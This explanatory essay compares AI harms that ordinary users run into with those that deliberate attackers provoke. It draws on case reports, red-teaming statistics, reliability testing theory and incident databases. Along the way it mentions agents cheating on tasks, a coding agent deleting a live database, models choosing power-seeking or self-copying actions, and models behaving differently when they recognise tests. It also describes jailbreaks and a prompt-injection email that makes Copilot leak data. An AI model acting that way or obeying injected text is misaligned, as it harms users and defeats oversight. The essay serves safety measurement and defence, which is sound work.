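# Harms found by ordinary users and harms found by deliberate attackers

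## What counts as a harm, an ordinary user and an attacker

AI systems such as chatbots and image generators sometimes give people dangerous advice, produce abusive material or take actions that do damage. People discover these failures mainly by running into them in everyday use or by deliberately looking for them. An *ordinary user* is a person who uses an AI system for its normal purposes, without trying to make it fail. A *deliberate attacker* is a person or program that tries to make the system do what its developer forbids, whether to cause harm or to test it.

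*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) documents a harm from everyday use. A 60-year-old man had read that table salt (sodium chloride) was bad for him and wanted to cut chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it in place of salt for three months. He then came to an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. The paper traces his paranoia and hallucinations to bromide, an ingredient of many early twentieth-century sedatives. His blood held 1,700 milligrams of bromide per litre, and the upper limit of the normal range is 7.3. He spent three weeks in hospital, some of that time under an involuntary psychiatric hold.

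The other case began in June 2026, when Amazon researchers testing Claude Fable 5, a new model from the AI company Anthropic, found a *jailbreak*, an input crafted to get past a model's safeguards and obtain output it would normally refuse. According to the technology news site The Decoder, the model then identified several software vulnerabilities. In one instance it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw, and the researchers took their finding to the US Commerce Department, as the Miami Herald (2026) reported. On 12 June the government put export controls on Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5, barring foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it could not check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Fable 5 came back worldwide on 1 July. The company protested that a "narrow potential jailbreak" was no reason to recall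 a commercial model, as quoted in IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* (2026).

A man poisoned himself and ChatGPT stayed on sale, while a demonstration by researchers led to a model being unavailable to all its users for nearly three weeks. The failures that ordinary users meet might differ from those that attackers provoke in kind (bad health advice versus exploit code), frequency or severity. These two cases cannot settle whether or how they differ, because both became known for being unusual.

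### Outputs, harms and discoveries

Amazon's researchers obtained a *harmful output*, meaning a response that someone judges unsafe under a written standard, whether or not it hurts anyone. The man with bromide poisoning was part of an *incident*, meaning an event in which an AI system contributed to harm or nearly did. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) draws a similar line between first-order effects, a system's immediate outputs, and second-order effects, the longer-term consequences of people using it. The paper criticizes standard tests of AI models for measuring first-order effects and offering little on second-order ones. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), a study of reported incidents, adds the requirement of a direct causal link between what the system did and the harm that followed.

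Harm can follow from an output that no standard would flag, so harms are not simply a subset of harmful outputs, some of which harm nobody. In the bromide case, Eichenberger and colleagues never saw the man's conversation, and they suspected that the swap he read about was meant for some other purpose, such as cleaning. Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* is less careful and says the chatbot suggested the swap to the patient outright. When Eichenberger and colleagues asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, bromide was among the answers. The reply noted that context mattered, but it contained no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. A grader who saw only that reply, with no sign that the question was about food, might well have passed it as a chemistry answer.

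Harmful outputs also vary widely. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, separates a one-off toxic reply from a *universal jailbreak*, which a user can apply repeatedly to get accurate help with a harmful project that takes many exchanges. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a scale for rating jailbreaks, modelled on the scores that security teams give to software flaws. According to Ferreira's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (2026), the scale grades a jailbreak by the capability it adds, its scope and how easily people can deploy it. These criteria measure what an attack could make possible and don't count the people hurt. The bromide reply would get no score because it didn't involve a jailbreak.

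Known failures are also only some of the failures a system has. When the doctors asked ChatGPT what could replace chloride, it suggested bromide, so other people who asked may have got the same answer. This instance is on record because one man acted on what he read, fell ill and told his doctors, who then wrote a paper. The number of failures found by deliberate attack depends on how much effort goes into the search. OpenAI reported in its safety documentation for the GPT-5.6 models that it spent more than 700,000 GPU hours on an automated search for universal jailbreaks, in addition to the work of human experts and outside testers. It also undertook to keep searching after release, and to reproduce and mitigate jailbreaks as people reported them. A long list of known jailbreaks could therefore result from a weak model or a diligent search, and some of them will have stopped working by the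 time anyone reads the list.

### Intent and technique

The word "adversarial" tends to conflate a person's intent, which may be benign or malicious, with their technique, which may be plain or crafted to get past safeguards. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), which collected jailbreaks to train models against them, separates the two. Its 262,000 training examples include harmful and benign requests, each in direct and adversarial forms. However, those labels apply to texts, and a text seldom shows who wrote it or why. Hoffmann likewise argues that a model lacks the context to recognise malicious intent, so a guardrail that stops it from writing phishing emails will probably also stop it from writing some honest ones.

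Sorting people instead of texts gives four cells.

| | Plain request | Crafted technique |
|---|---|---|
| **Benign intent** | A man asks a chatbot what could replace chloride | A researcher tests a model's safeguards; a novelist works around a refusal to describe a gory scene |
| **Malicious intent** | Forum users make hateful recordings in celebrities' voices with an ordinary voice generator | A criminal uses a jailbreak to get malware written |

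Most comparisons of ordinary users with attackers focus on the top left and bottom right cells. The other two are easy to forget, but they include many people.

Some malicious users need no jailbreak. The forum users in the table, for example, were 4chan members who used an ElevenLabs voice model to impersonate celebrities in 2023. Hoffmann classifies the episode as misuse, in which the user of an otherwise legitimate product intends harm, and keeps a separate category for attacks on the AI system itself. Such misuse can succeed for two reasons, and testing a model against jailbreaks would catch neither. The system may comply with a *plain harmful request*, in which a person openly asks for forbidden help. Or the request may look innocent, as a request for a persuasive email does, so the system has nothing to refuse.

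People who mean no harm often try to get around safeguards. Grosse and Ebert (2025), in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, surveyed 906 British adults who used a chatbot at least weekly, drawn from a representative sample of 3,270. About 28% said they had tried to make the chatbot produce something it had at first refused, half of them more than once. Entertainment, curiosity about the chatbot's limits and wanting a specific piece of information were about equally common motives. One respondent was writing a book with a gory scene, and another felt that the chatbot had misread an innocent request.

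The figure comes from a survey that Grosse and Ebert ran in the summer of 2024, on the models of that time, and it relies on people's own reports. Their question would also count people who only reworded a request, without crafting a technique, and "specific information" could include some malicious purposes. Even with a generous discount for these problems, many people who type something resembling an attack are amusing themselves or trying to get their work done, so a company that counted every such attempt as hostile would greatly overestimate the number of attackers it faces.

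Professional testers, like these hobbyists, use crafted techniques with benign intent. Their work, called *red teaming*, is the authorised attempt to provoke failures in a system so that people can measure or fix them. Hoffmann found that most of the attacks recorded in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI harms and near misses, still took place in experimental settings and led to no real-world harm. Researchers therefore learn about attacks largely from people who mean no harm, and have to infer whether malicious people would try the same things or succeed at them.

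### Where the grid strains

Hoffmann treats intent as a spectrum and uses the two-way split only as a convenience. Some users show why.

One is the person who asks for something dangerous without meaning to harm anyone else. Harrison Dupré's (2026) *Woman Dies After ChatGPT Coached Her to Decrease Dose of Medication* reports that a family is suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT coached a woman to stop taking her epilepsy medication and that she died as a result. CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* covers another suit, which accuses the company of practising medicine without a licence. These are one side's claims in litigation. If they are accurate, both people were ordinary users making plain requests, and they belong in the top left cell with the man who gave up salt.

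The distinction is harder to apply when a person in distress asks for a means of self-harm, is refused and rewords the request. Read literally, the definition makes this person an attacker, since they are trying to get what the developer forbids. It makes more sense to count them as an ordinary user whose technique has moved towards the crafted side, because the safeguard exists to protect them and they would suffer any resulting harm. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) shows the same ambiguity in its contents list, which puts mental-health tests with "adversarial user simulations" under safety, but jailbreaks and prompt injection under robustness.

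A child using a chatbot for homework or company is an ordinary user, but the standard for harm is different. A reply about fasting that would be acceptable for a healthy adult might count as harmful when the reader is thirteen. OpenAI first included under-18 evaluations, scored against teen-specific safety standards, in its August 2026 update to GPT-5.6. Failure rates from tests without such a standard are weak evidence of how often a product fails teenagers, however many of them were using it.

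*Prompt injection* also does not fit the grid, but for a different reason, since it involves two people. A third party plants instructions in material that the AI reads, such as a web page or an attached document, and so turns an innocent user's system against them. Usage varies, and Hoffmann applies the term to jailbreaks that users type themselves. The narrower meaning is more useful for comparing users with attackers because it distinguishes the victim from the attacker. In this sense, an ordinary user makes a plain, benign request and suffers harm caused by text that an attacker crafted with malicious intent.

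Exposure to this risk is fairly common. Grosse and Ebert found that 12% of people who used chatbots at work, and 8% of those who used them in their free time, both uploaded material they had not created and gave the chatbot access to other programs, such as email or a calendar. If the uploaded material contains an injected instruction, the chatbot could use those programs to carry it out. The survey did not measure how often such attacks occur, or how often they succeed against *agents*, AI systems that take actions as well as replying in text.

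### Sources of evidence, and two rates

Evidence about these failures comes from four sources. Incident reports describe events in which an AI system contributed to harm or nearly did, and they usually reach a database through the press. Conversation logs are records of real exchanges between users and an AI system, which researchers can search for harmful outputs. In user studies, researchers question people about their experience, as Grosse and Ebert did, or observe them using a system over several sessions, which Schwartz and colleagues call field testing. In red-team exercises, people or programs attack a system, and researchers record which attacks succeed. Schwartz and colleagues see red teaming and field testing as complementary, because field testing determines how far the failures identified by red teaming extend into regular use.

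The results arrive as two sorts of number. An *attack success rate* is the share of attack attempts that an evaluator judges to have produced harmful output. A *base rate* is how often a failure occurs in normal use, per conversation, per user or per task:

attack success rate = successful attempts ÷ attack attempts

base rate = failures ÷ ordinary conversations (or users, or tasks)

Even the first of these varies with what one counts. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests run by an AI security company, gives the chance that a model's safeguards break within one attempt. For jailbreaks seeking help with chemical weapons, the figure in November 2026 was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. *WildTeaming at Scale*, by contrast, has results for 159 harmful requests with repeated tries at each. Its figure for a 2023 version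 of GPT-4 was 79.9%, after an average of 8.6 tries per success. (Evaluators also disagree about what a successful attack is.)

The difference between the chance of success in one attempt and in many is mostly arithmetic. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. An attacker reaches an even chance after about 50 attempts at 1.4% per attempt, and after about 12 at 5.7%. Real attempts are not independent, so an attacker may do better than this by learning from each refusal, or worse by repeating an approach that never works.

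Gray Swan also publishes a test with no attacker, which measures the share of runs in which an agent cheats to complete an ordinary task. Gemini 4 Neon scored 8.0%. This is closer to a base rate, but it is an average over 25 test scenarios, and nobody knows how often people's real tasks resemble them. Comparing 8.0% with 5.7% also doesn't show that cheating is the more common problem, because the total number of incidents of each kind depends on how many tasks people hand to agents and how many attacks people attempt.

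Suppose a chatbot has 100 million ordinary conversations in a day and fails harmfully in one out of every 100,000. Suppose also that attackers make 10,000 attempts that day and succeed in 5% of them. The attackers' success rate is 5,000 times the failure rate in ordinary use, but ordinary use produces 1,000 harmful failures and the attackers produce 500.

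## Why everyday use and deliberate attack find different failures

Ordinary users mostly find failures that are common in everyday use. If a chatbot gives a dangerously wrong answer in one conversation out of 10,000, its users will soon see it, but they may go years without seeing one that occurs once in a billion conversations. A deliberate attacker wants the worst output the system can produce, however rare it would be in ordinary use. Attackers type things that almost nobody else would, keep whatever seems to be working and drop the rest. A careful study of everyday use and a careful attack on the same model can therefore produce lists of failures with little in common.

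### The chance of finding a failure

If a failure has probability *p* in each conversation, and conversations are independent of one another, the chance that at least one of *N* conversations contains it has the same form as an attacker's chance over repeated attempts:

chance of occurring at least once = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

For the developer to hear of the failure from users, somebody also has to notice it and report it:

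expected user reports = *N* × *p* × chance of noticing × chance of reporting

An attacker's chance doesn't depend on how common the failure is in ordinary use. It depends on whether the attacker is looking for that kind of failure at all (the scope of the search), on the chance *a* that one attempt triggers it, and on the number of attempts *M* that the budget allows:

chance that an attacker finds it = 1 − (1 − *a*)^*M* if it is in scope, and 0 if it is not

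Suppose that failure A, a wrong dose for a common painkiller, occurs in 1 in 10,000 ordinary chats, and that failure B, usable instructions for a chemical weapon, occurs in 1 in a billion. An attacker who wants B can trigger it once in 100 tries. Suppose too that half of the affected users notice something wrong, and that one in a hundred of those reports it. (These numbers are invented; measured rates come from conversation logs.)

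| | Failure A | Failure B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a test of 10,000 ordinary chats contains it | 63% | 0.001% |
| Occurrences at 100 million chats a day | 10,000 a day | One in about ten days |
| Expected user reports | 50 a day | One in about five and a half years |
| Chance that 300 attempts to get weapons instructions find it | 0 | 95% |

An attacker has a 95% chance of finding B in 300 tries. Ordinary users would need about 3 billion chats, a month of this chatbot's traffic, to have the same chance of seeing it. But the attacker learns nothing about painkillers from those tries, although A is reaching 10,000 people a day. The attacker's advantage also depends on having enough tries. If B took 100,000 tries on average instead of 100, the same 300 attempts would find it only 0.3% of the time. Capture-recapture, which uses the overlap between two searches to estimate how many failures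 nobody has found, is less reliable when the two lists differ this much.

The number of reports a failure produces can depend as much on whether users notice it as on how often it happens. If one failure is ten times as common as another but users are a hundred times less likely to notice it, it will produce a tenth as many reports. The man with bromide poisoning did not spot the problem himself. OpenAI has used AI judges to look for failures in conversations where the user's mood worsened. Such conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain breaches of the Model Spec, the company's written rules for how its models should behave. The judges also found some problems that users did not seem to notice. Users are probably more likely to report failures that annoy them than failures that mislead them without their realising.

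A test can find no failures even when the system would fail thousands of times a day in use. A failure with rate *p* has probability (1 − *p*)^10,000 of not appearing in 10,000 test chats, and this probability is 5% when *p* is about 3 in 10,000. By the rule of three, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate after *N* trials without a failure runs from zero to about 3/*N*. At 100 million chats a day, a rate of 3 in 10,000 means 30,000 failures a day, three times as many as A causes.

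Higher confidence requires more tests. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, calculated that 99% confidence in a failure rate no worse than 1 in 10,000 requires about 46,000 tests without a failure. Littlewood also cites a Bayesian result that after a continuously running system has gone some period without failure, we can claim only an even chance that it will get through another period of the same length. If the same holds for chatbots, we can claim only an even chance that one that has passed 10,000 test chats will get through its next 10,000 without failure, and at 100 million chats a day, those take about nine seconds.

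### Testing in proportion to use

Software engineers worked on this problem decades before chatbots. *Quantifying Software Validation* (Musa and Ackerman, 1989) defined a program's *operational profile* as the inputs it receives and the relative frequency of each. Testers choose their cases in proportion to those frequencies and record how long the program runs between failures. They stop when they can conclude from a statistical model, at their chosen level of confidence, that failures are rare enough. *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering* (Musa, 1993) extended the idea to the rest of development, proposing that managers allocate effort to each function according to its use.

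Musa and Ackerman also saw the reporting problem and urged suppliers to encourage customers to report minor failures as well as major ones. They suggested building usage meters into products, because a failure count means little unless you know how much the product was used.

In 1984, Edward Adams of IBM published data showing how widely failure rates can vary within one product. According to Ladkin's *Taking Software Seriously* (2005), the data came from design errors that customers reported between 1975 and 1980. Adams sorted the faults in nine products into eight classes by how often each fault would appear. In the table, which Littlewood reprints, about a third of each product's faults fall into the rarest class, and each of these would appear about once in 5,000 years. Faults in the most frequent class appear every 19 months on average, and they never make up much more than 1% of the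 total.

A few frequent faults therefore cause most of the failures. Hatton (2001), in *Exploring the Role of Diagnosis in Software Failure*, summarises Adams's result as around 2% of faults causing most of the observed failures, and adds that a third of faults practically never caused one. The table is consistent with this. If we divide each class's share of faults by its average time to appear, 1.9% of the first product's faults account for about two-thirds of its failures, and the rarest third of faults account for less than 1%.

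But whether a failure "practically never" happens depends on how much use a program gets. If a failure occurs once every 5,000 years on one machine, it will occur about twice a year across 10,000 machines. A popular chatbot gets far more use than that in a day, so its developer can't dismiss a fault because one user would need several lifetimes to encounter it.

Everyday use is also a slow way to find the faults that remain after the common ones are fixed. Littlewood describes a command and control system whose testers fixed each fault as it appeared. To raise the average time between failures from 289 seconds to 1,054, they needed nearly twelve times as much testing in total. The frequent faults had appeared first, and each later fault took longer to find and improved the system less when fixed.

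Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998), in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, compared testing by operational profile, which they call *operational testing*, with *debug testing*, in which testers choose inputs that they expect to break the program. Red teaming is a form of debug testing. In their model, a program has several groups of failing inputs, and one fix removes a whole group. Each group has a failure rate *q*, the chance that one ordinary use hits it, and a detection rate *d*, the chance that one debug test hits it. If testers fix everything they find, the expected failure rate after *T* tests is:

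after operational testing: the sum of *q*(1 − *q*)^*T* over all groups

after debug testing: the sum of *q*(1 − *d*)^*T* over all groups

With only one group, debug testing does better whenever *d* is larger than *q*. For failure B, *d* is 1 in 100 and *q* is 1 in a billion, so one attack attempt does as much to find it as 10 million ordinary chats. Attacking is therefore the better way to find B unless an attempt costs 10 million times as much as a chat.

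When a program has many groups of failing inputs, the testers who find more failures may do less for reliability. Frankl and colleagues describe a "debugger's nightmare", in which testers fix one failure after another but the program hardly improves, because ordinary use would almost never have triggered any of them. In one example, a program has one large group of failing inputs, which ordinary use hits 1 time in 100, and five small groups, each hit 1 time in 1,000. Debug testers with good intuition have an even chance of hitting each small group. In six tests, they find at least one failure 97% of the time, compared with 9% for operational testers. Yet the operational testers are slightly more likely to bring the total failure rate down to a target of 1 in 100 (5.8% against 4.1%), because all six of their tests could hit the large group, while only one of the debug tests could. The debug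 testers still leave a lower failure rate on average, so the example is not a reason to abandon their method, but it shows that the number of failures a team finds is a poor measure of how much safer the product has become.

By this count, fixing A prevents 10,000 failures a day and fixing B prevents one every ten days. But Frankl and colleagues deliberately left the consequences of failure out of their model, and suggest applying it separately to each level of severity. For the two fixes to be worth the same, a failure from B would have to be 100,000 times as harmful as one from A, which could be true if A usually leads to an upset stomach and B to a chemical weapon.

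### How far the comparison with older software goes

Littlewood stresses that a product's reliability depends on its environment. An operating system can be dependable at one site and troublesome at another, so results from one environment do not predict reliability in the next. The protection software for the Sizewell B nuclear power station went through about 46,000 test demands, but these were not statistically representative of real demands and could not support a direct claim about reliability. After weighing all the evidence, experts accepted a claim of one failure in 1,000 demands instead of the one in 10,000 originally required.

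The same reasoning applies to language models. A list of harmful requests is useful for finding weaknesses, but it doesn't reflect how often users make each request, so its failure rate doesn't estimate the rate in ordinary use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (OpenAI, June 2026) describes a method much closer to operational testing. OpenAI takes recent conversations without identifying details, removes the old model's last reply and has an unreleased model write a new one. It searches the new replies for unfamiliar kinds of failure and counts the familiar ones to estimate how often each will occur after release. Once the model is released, OpenAI can check the estimates against real traffic, as The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* explains. Another reason OpenAI gives for using real conversations is that models have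 become better at recognising tests and may behave differently when they do.

The profile has to be current. OpenAI doubts that WildChat, a public collection of chats that users agreed to share, represents today's private traffic. Those users may have held back their more sensitive conversations, and the way people use AI has changed a lot in the past few years. Even a recent conversation is a limited test case, because the user was replying to the older model. Having the new model rewrite the last reply can't show how the conversation would have gone if it had answered from the start.

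In the older work, Frankl and colleagues also assume that each input either always fails or always succeeds. This fits language models badly because a model normally generates its words partly at random, so the same question might get 999 safe answers and one dangerous one. Each input therefore has its own probability of failure, and the overall failure rate is the average of these probabilities, weighted by how often people type each input.

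Their model also assumes that testers notice every failure and that fixes introduce no new ones. The second assumption was optimistic even for conventional software, since Hatton cites evidence that one correction in seven was faulty. It is more doubtful for a language model, because further training to stop one bad answer can change its answers to unrelated questions. Testers can also miss a failure that looks harmless, as the bromide reply did.

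The largest difference is that attackers learn. B occurred once in a billion chats because nobody was trying to cause it. If a working attack spreads and 1,000 people a day try it once, B will occur about ten times a day instead of once in ten days. The attack is then part of the operational profile, and a forecast based on last month's conversations will be too low by a factor of 100.

### Forecasting failures too rare to test

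Developers want to know about failures such as B before release, without running billions of tests. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) developed a method that uses failed attempts as evidence. If a tester makes 100 requests for forbidden information and the model refuses them all, some of those requests may still have been much closer to succeeding than others. Sending each request many times reveals the difference, because one might produce the forbidden answer in 1 of every 1,000 replies and another in 1 of every million. Jones and colleagues call this share the request's *elicitation probability*.

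The greatest risk usually comes from the few requests with the highest elicitation probabilities, so the method uses only the top ten in the test set. It converts each probability *p* to a score:

ψ = −log(−log *p*)

On this scale, 1 in a billion scores −3.0, 1 in 100 scores −1.5 and 1 in 2 scores 0.4. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs and lows, gives some reason to expect a simple pattern among the highest scores:

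log(share of requests scoring above ψ) = *a*ψ + *b*

This is a straight line. The method fits *a* and *b* to the ten points and extends the line to untested requests. Among *n* requests, the riskiest should lie roughly where the share equals 1/*n*. A test with 1,000 requests shows how risk grows from the top 1% to the top 0.1%, and extending the line gives a forecast for the top 0.001%, the single riskiest request in 100,000.

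To check the forecasts, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 requests for instructions on each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Forecasts of the single riskiest request were less accurate, with an average error of 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or about fiftyfold, across all the models and test sizes they tried. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, was off by about 250-fold. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the tail method. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they reassure the developer.

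Most of these experiments measured the chance of one particular sentence or keyword, which takes much less computation than generating and grading full replies. Forecasts were more accurate in a smaller experiment that used full replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku. They were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average, and 75% of them correctly predicted when the riskiest request would succeed more than half the time.

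The method also works without an attacker. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions a business uses to set up a model as, for example, a sales or medical assistant. They asked the model to choose between two actions, one of which would give it more power, keep it running or copy it elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest chance that it would choose that action were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the bell-curve method. When no system prompt in the test set had made the bad choice more likely than not, the errors were closer, at 0.14 and 0.18. A model wrote the questions, which were short and multiple-choice, and the answers may not predict what a model does in open-ended work.

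Jones and colleagues never forecast more than a thousandfold increase in requests from test to deployment, because checking a larger one would require millions or billions of requests. Going from a 10,000-chat test to one day at 100 million chats is a ten-thousandfold increase, which is outside that range. They also assumed that requests after release come from the same distribution as those in the test, and that attackers do not adapt when the model refuses. The forecasts are therefore better suited to a crowd of people making casual attempts than to an expert who studies each refusal.

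Later work studies even smaller probabilities. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that safety training makes undesirable responses rare without eliminating them, so responses too unlikely for testers to see will still occur after release. It adapts methods from statistical physics and computational chemistry, where researchers have long simulated very rare events. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) proposes an efficient way to estimate the probability of harmful outputs, partly to guide release decisions.

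*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) considers probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. One technique it examines breaks a rare event into a series of steps and estimates the chance of each step given the one before. For example, nine steps with a one-in-ten chance each multiply to one in a billion, and a researcher can measure a one-in-ten chance with a modest number of samples. The paper also proposes a score for such estimates that measures errors approximately as a proportion of the true value and lets researchers penalise underestimates more heavily than overestimates. On an ordinary scale, an estimator that always returned zero would look almost perfect because the true values are so small.

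### What chance can reach and what takes a search

Some attackers rely mostly on repetition, sending many randomly varied versions of a request that each have a small chance of success. If that chance is 1 in 10,000, then 30,000 versions give a 95% chance that at least one works, even if none of them is clever. Jones and colleagues found that the chance of getting at least one harmful answer could be high even when no single request was likely to produce it. In one comparison, they also correctly forecast that a tester with a fixed budget would find a riskier request by generating ten times as many with a cheaper model than by paying for a stronger one.

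Ordinary users also produce random variation. They misspell words, phrase the same question in thousands of ways and ask for another answer when they dislike the first. A million people asking about the same subject produce more random variation than most attackers can, so they will reach some of the failures that attackers find by repetition. This only happens when users ask for something similar to what attackers request, so questions about roses won't expose failures involving weapons instructions. But the overlap is plausible for medicines, self-harm and other subjects that ordinary users raise themselves, and Grosse and Ebert's survey suggests that many users persist after a refusal.

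A search that learns from each result can go much further. It may end at a strange string of text that no user would type, and Jones and colleagues warn that such optimisation can find examples too rare to come up in practice. It can also miss failures that do come up, if it searches the wrong kind of input or settles too early on a mediocre attack. When an attacker finds a failure, a developer can get some idea of how much it matters for ordinary users by making small random changes to the input. If the failure still occurs after most of these changes, ordinary users may well reach it by accident. If changing one character makes it disappear, people who have a copy of the exact text are the most likely to cause it.

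## Incident reports: which harms become public and how they are counted

When a user reports a failure to the developer, the record normally stays inside the company. Outsiders can count the failure only if somebody publishes an account of it and somebody else adds that account to a public collection. Hoffmann considers the AI Incident Database the most comprehensive of these collections. Its editors gather news stories, court papers and other public documents about harm from AI. The aim is to prevent repeats, as it is for similar databases in aviation and computer security.

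### From a court filing to a database entry

The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) uses as an example an emergency motion that the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed in a bankruptcy case. The motion contained legal errors generated by an AI tool. Such errors are fairly easy to catch because the filing is public and the judge and opposing lawyers have reason to look up the cases it cites. If a colleague had spotted them in a draft, the database would not have counted an incident, since its editors normally leave out mistakes that never get beyond private drafting.

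Once someone submits a source, an editor checks whether there was a specific event, whether an AI system can be identified, whether the system helped cause the harm, whether there was real harm or a credible near miss, and whether the evidence is good enough. To decide whether the system helped cause the harm, the editor considers whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without it. A near miss counts only if something outside the system prevented the harm. For example, it is a near miss if a bank clerk stops a customer from sending money to a scammer who used a cloned voice, but usually not if a robot detects its own fault and shuts down.

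The editor then writes a title and a description of about 500 characters, dates the incident to the day of the filing and lists the law firm as the party that used the AI. They include the developer's name only if a source gives it. Later articles about the motion or a court sanction become further reports on the same incident. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) quotes MIT figures showing that the database held 5,499 reports on 1,366 incidents in March 2026, or about four reports per incident. Counting reports instead of incidents therefore makes the total about four times as high and gives the most weight to the most famous cases.

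One incident can also cover many harms. A disinformation campaign with hundreds of fake posts may be a single entry. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2025) point out in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* that a popular chatbot with a small error rate can fail thousands of people in the same way. The database's editors have a category for close repeats of a known incident, but they can only use it for repeats that somebody has written about.

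These rules exclude most of what ordinary users and attackers find. A chatbot's wrong answer is not an incident if nobody relies on it, nor is a researcher's demonstration of a jailbreak if it harms nobody. Atherton and McGregor class most such demonstrations as "issues", meaning hazards that have not yet led to a harmful event. The rule is only a presumption, and some demonstrations have been recorded as incidents, as Hoffmann's finding about experimental attacks shows.

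*The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a collection of 487 records about AI agents, includes both realised harms and harms that were only demonstrated, and labels them differently. A coding agent from the software company Replit reportedly deleted a customer's live database in July 2025, and the registry labels this as realised harm. It labels an attack in which a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data as demonstrated, because nobody documented harm to a customer, although the title of a paper on the attack calls it a "real-world exploit".

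### How many incidents there are

The editors number incidents in the order they add them, so readers can check other people's totals. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, lists 109 additions from February to April 2026, ending at number 1,470. Atherton's earlier roundups list 101 additions from August to October 2025 and 108 from November 2025 to January 2026. Another 148 additions from May to July 2026 brought the numbering to 1,618. MIT's March figure of 1,366 fits this sequence.

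Writing in October 2025, Hoffmann counted 279 additions since the start of the year. At the roundups' pace of about 35 a month, the total for 2025 would be between 350 and 390. This total counts entries by when editors added them, and many of the events happened before 2025. The February to April 2026 batch, for example, includes a sinus operation from 2022 and a deepfake of the footballer Luka Modrić from 2023. A chart by date of event will therefore keep changing for years as editors add older events.

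In *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (TIME, 2026), Booth reported that incidents rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the first ten months of 2025 had passed the 2024 total. Atherton told Booth that the rise partly reflects closer attention from journalists. In an automated news monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, incidents have fallen as a share of all news about AI. More coverage of AI in general could therefore account for some of the growth, although wider use of AI would increase both coverage and harm.

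The OECD monitor lists about 19,000 entries, roughly twelve times as many as the AI Incident Database had in July. It also counts "hazards", events that could plausibly lead to harm. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) warns that the two collections define incidents differently. It argues that even a database that overcounts some incidents probably gives a reasonable lower bound for most kinds of incident, because so much harm goes unreported.

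### Sorting incidents by intent

The database's page for an MIT classification scheme lists 560 incidents as unintentional (57%), 416 as intentional and 12 as other. These 988 incidents account for only about three-fifths of the incident numbers that editors had assigned by July 2026. MIT runs its own AI Incident Tracker on the full database and classifies about half of the incidents as intentional.

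These figures sort incidents by intent, not by whether an ordinary user or an attacker was involved. MIT defines an incident as intentional if the harm was an expected result of pursuing a goal. An incident caused by a company's deliberately deceptive product would count as intentional, even though nobody attacked the AI. The same page names a human as the main cause of only 281 incidents and "other" for 8, so the AI itself is the main cause of at least 127 of the 416 intentional incidents. Many victims of the unintentional incidents never used an AI system. Hoffmann found at least eleven incidents of wrongful arrest after a faulty match by facial recognition software.

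Hoffmann's own scheme has six mechanisms of harm, three intentional and three unintentional.

| Mechanism | How the harm arises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | The developer builds the system for a harmful purpose | "Nudify" apps make fake nude pictures of real people |
| Misuse | A user turns a legitimate system to a harmful purpose | State-sponsored hackers use ChatGPT for phishing |
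| Attack on the AI system | Someone exploits a weakness in the system or gets past its safeguards | Users jailbreak ChatGPT soon after its release to get violent content |
| AI failure | The system makes an error, breaks down or gives biased results | A faulty algorithm in Arkansas cuts home care for disabled people |
| Failure of human oversight | The people supervising the system miss its errors or defer to it | Voice software flags 97% of recorded English tests as suspicious, and reviewers still invalidate more than half of those |
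| Integration harm | The system works as intended, but in a setting where it does damage | Scheduling software at Starbucks saves money and leaves staff with unpredictable hours |

Hoffmann applied the scheme to a random sample of 200 incidents and found that AI failure was the most common mechanism, with 89 incidents. In 48 cases, outsiders could not tell harm by design from misuse because they could not see which model the perpetrators had used. The results also depend on which incidents are sampled. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (2025) classified 133 incidents involving systems in production. Unreliable outputs and bias were the most common categories, and the paper argues that academic papers often concentrate too heavily on attacks.

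### Letting a language model do the sorting

Hoffmann sorted incidents by hand, but MIT's figures come from a language model in its tracker. The model reads the news reports attached to each incident and classifies the type of risk, the intent and the likely causes. It also scores the severity of the harm in each of ten categories, so users can find, for example, every incident in which malicious actors caused severe or catastrophic harm.

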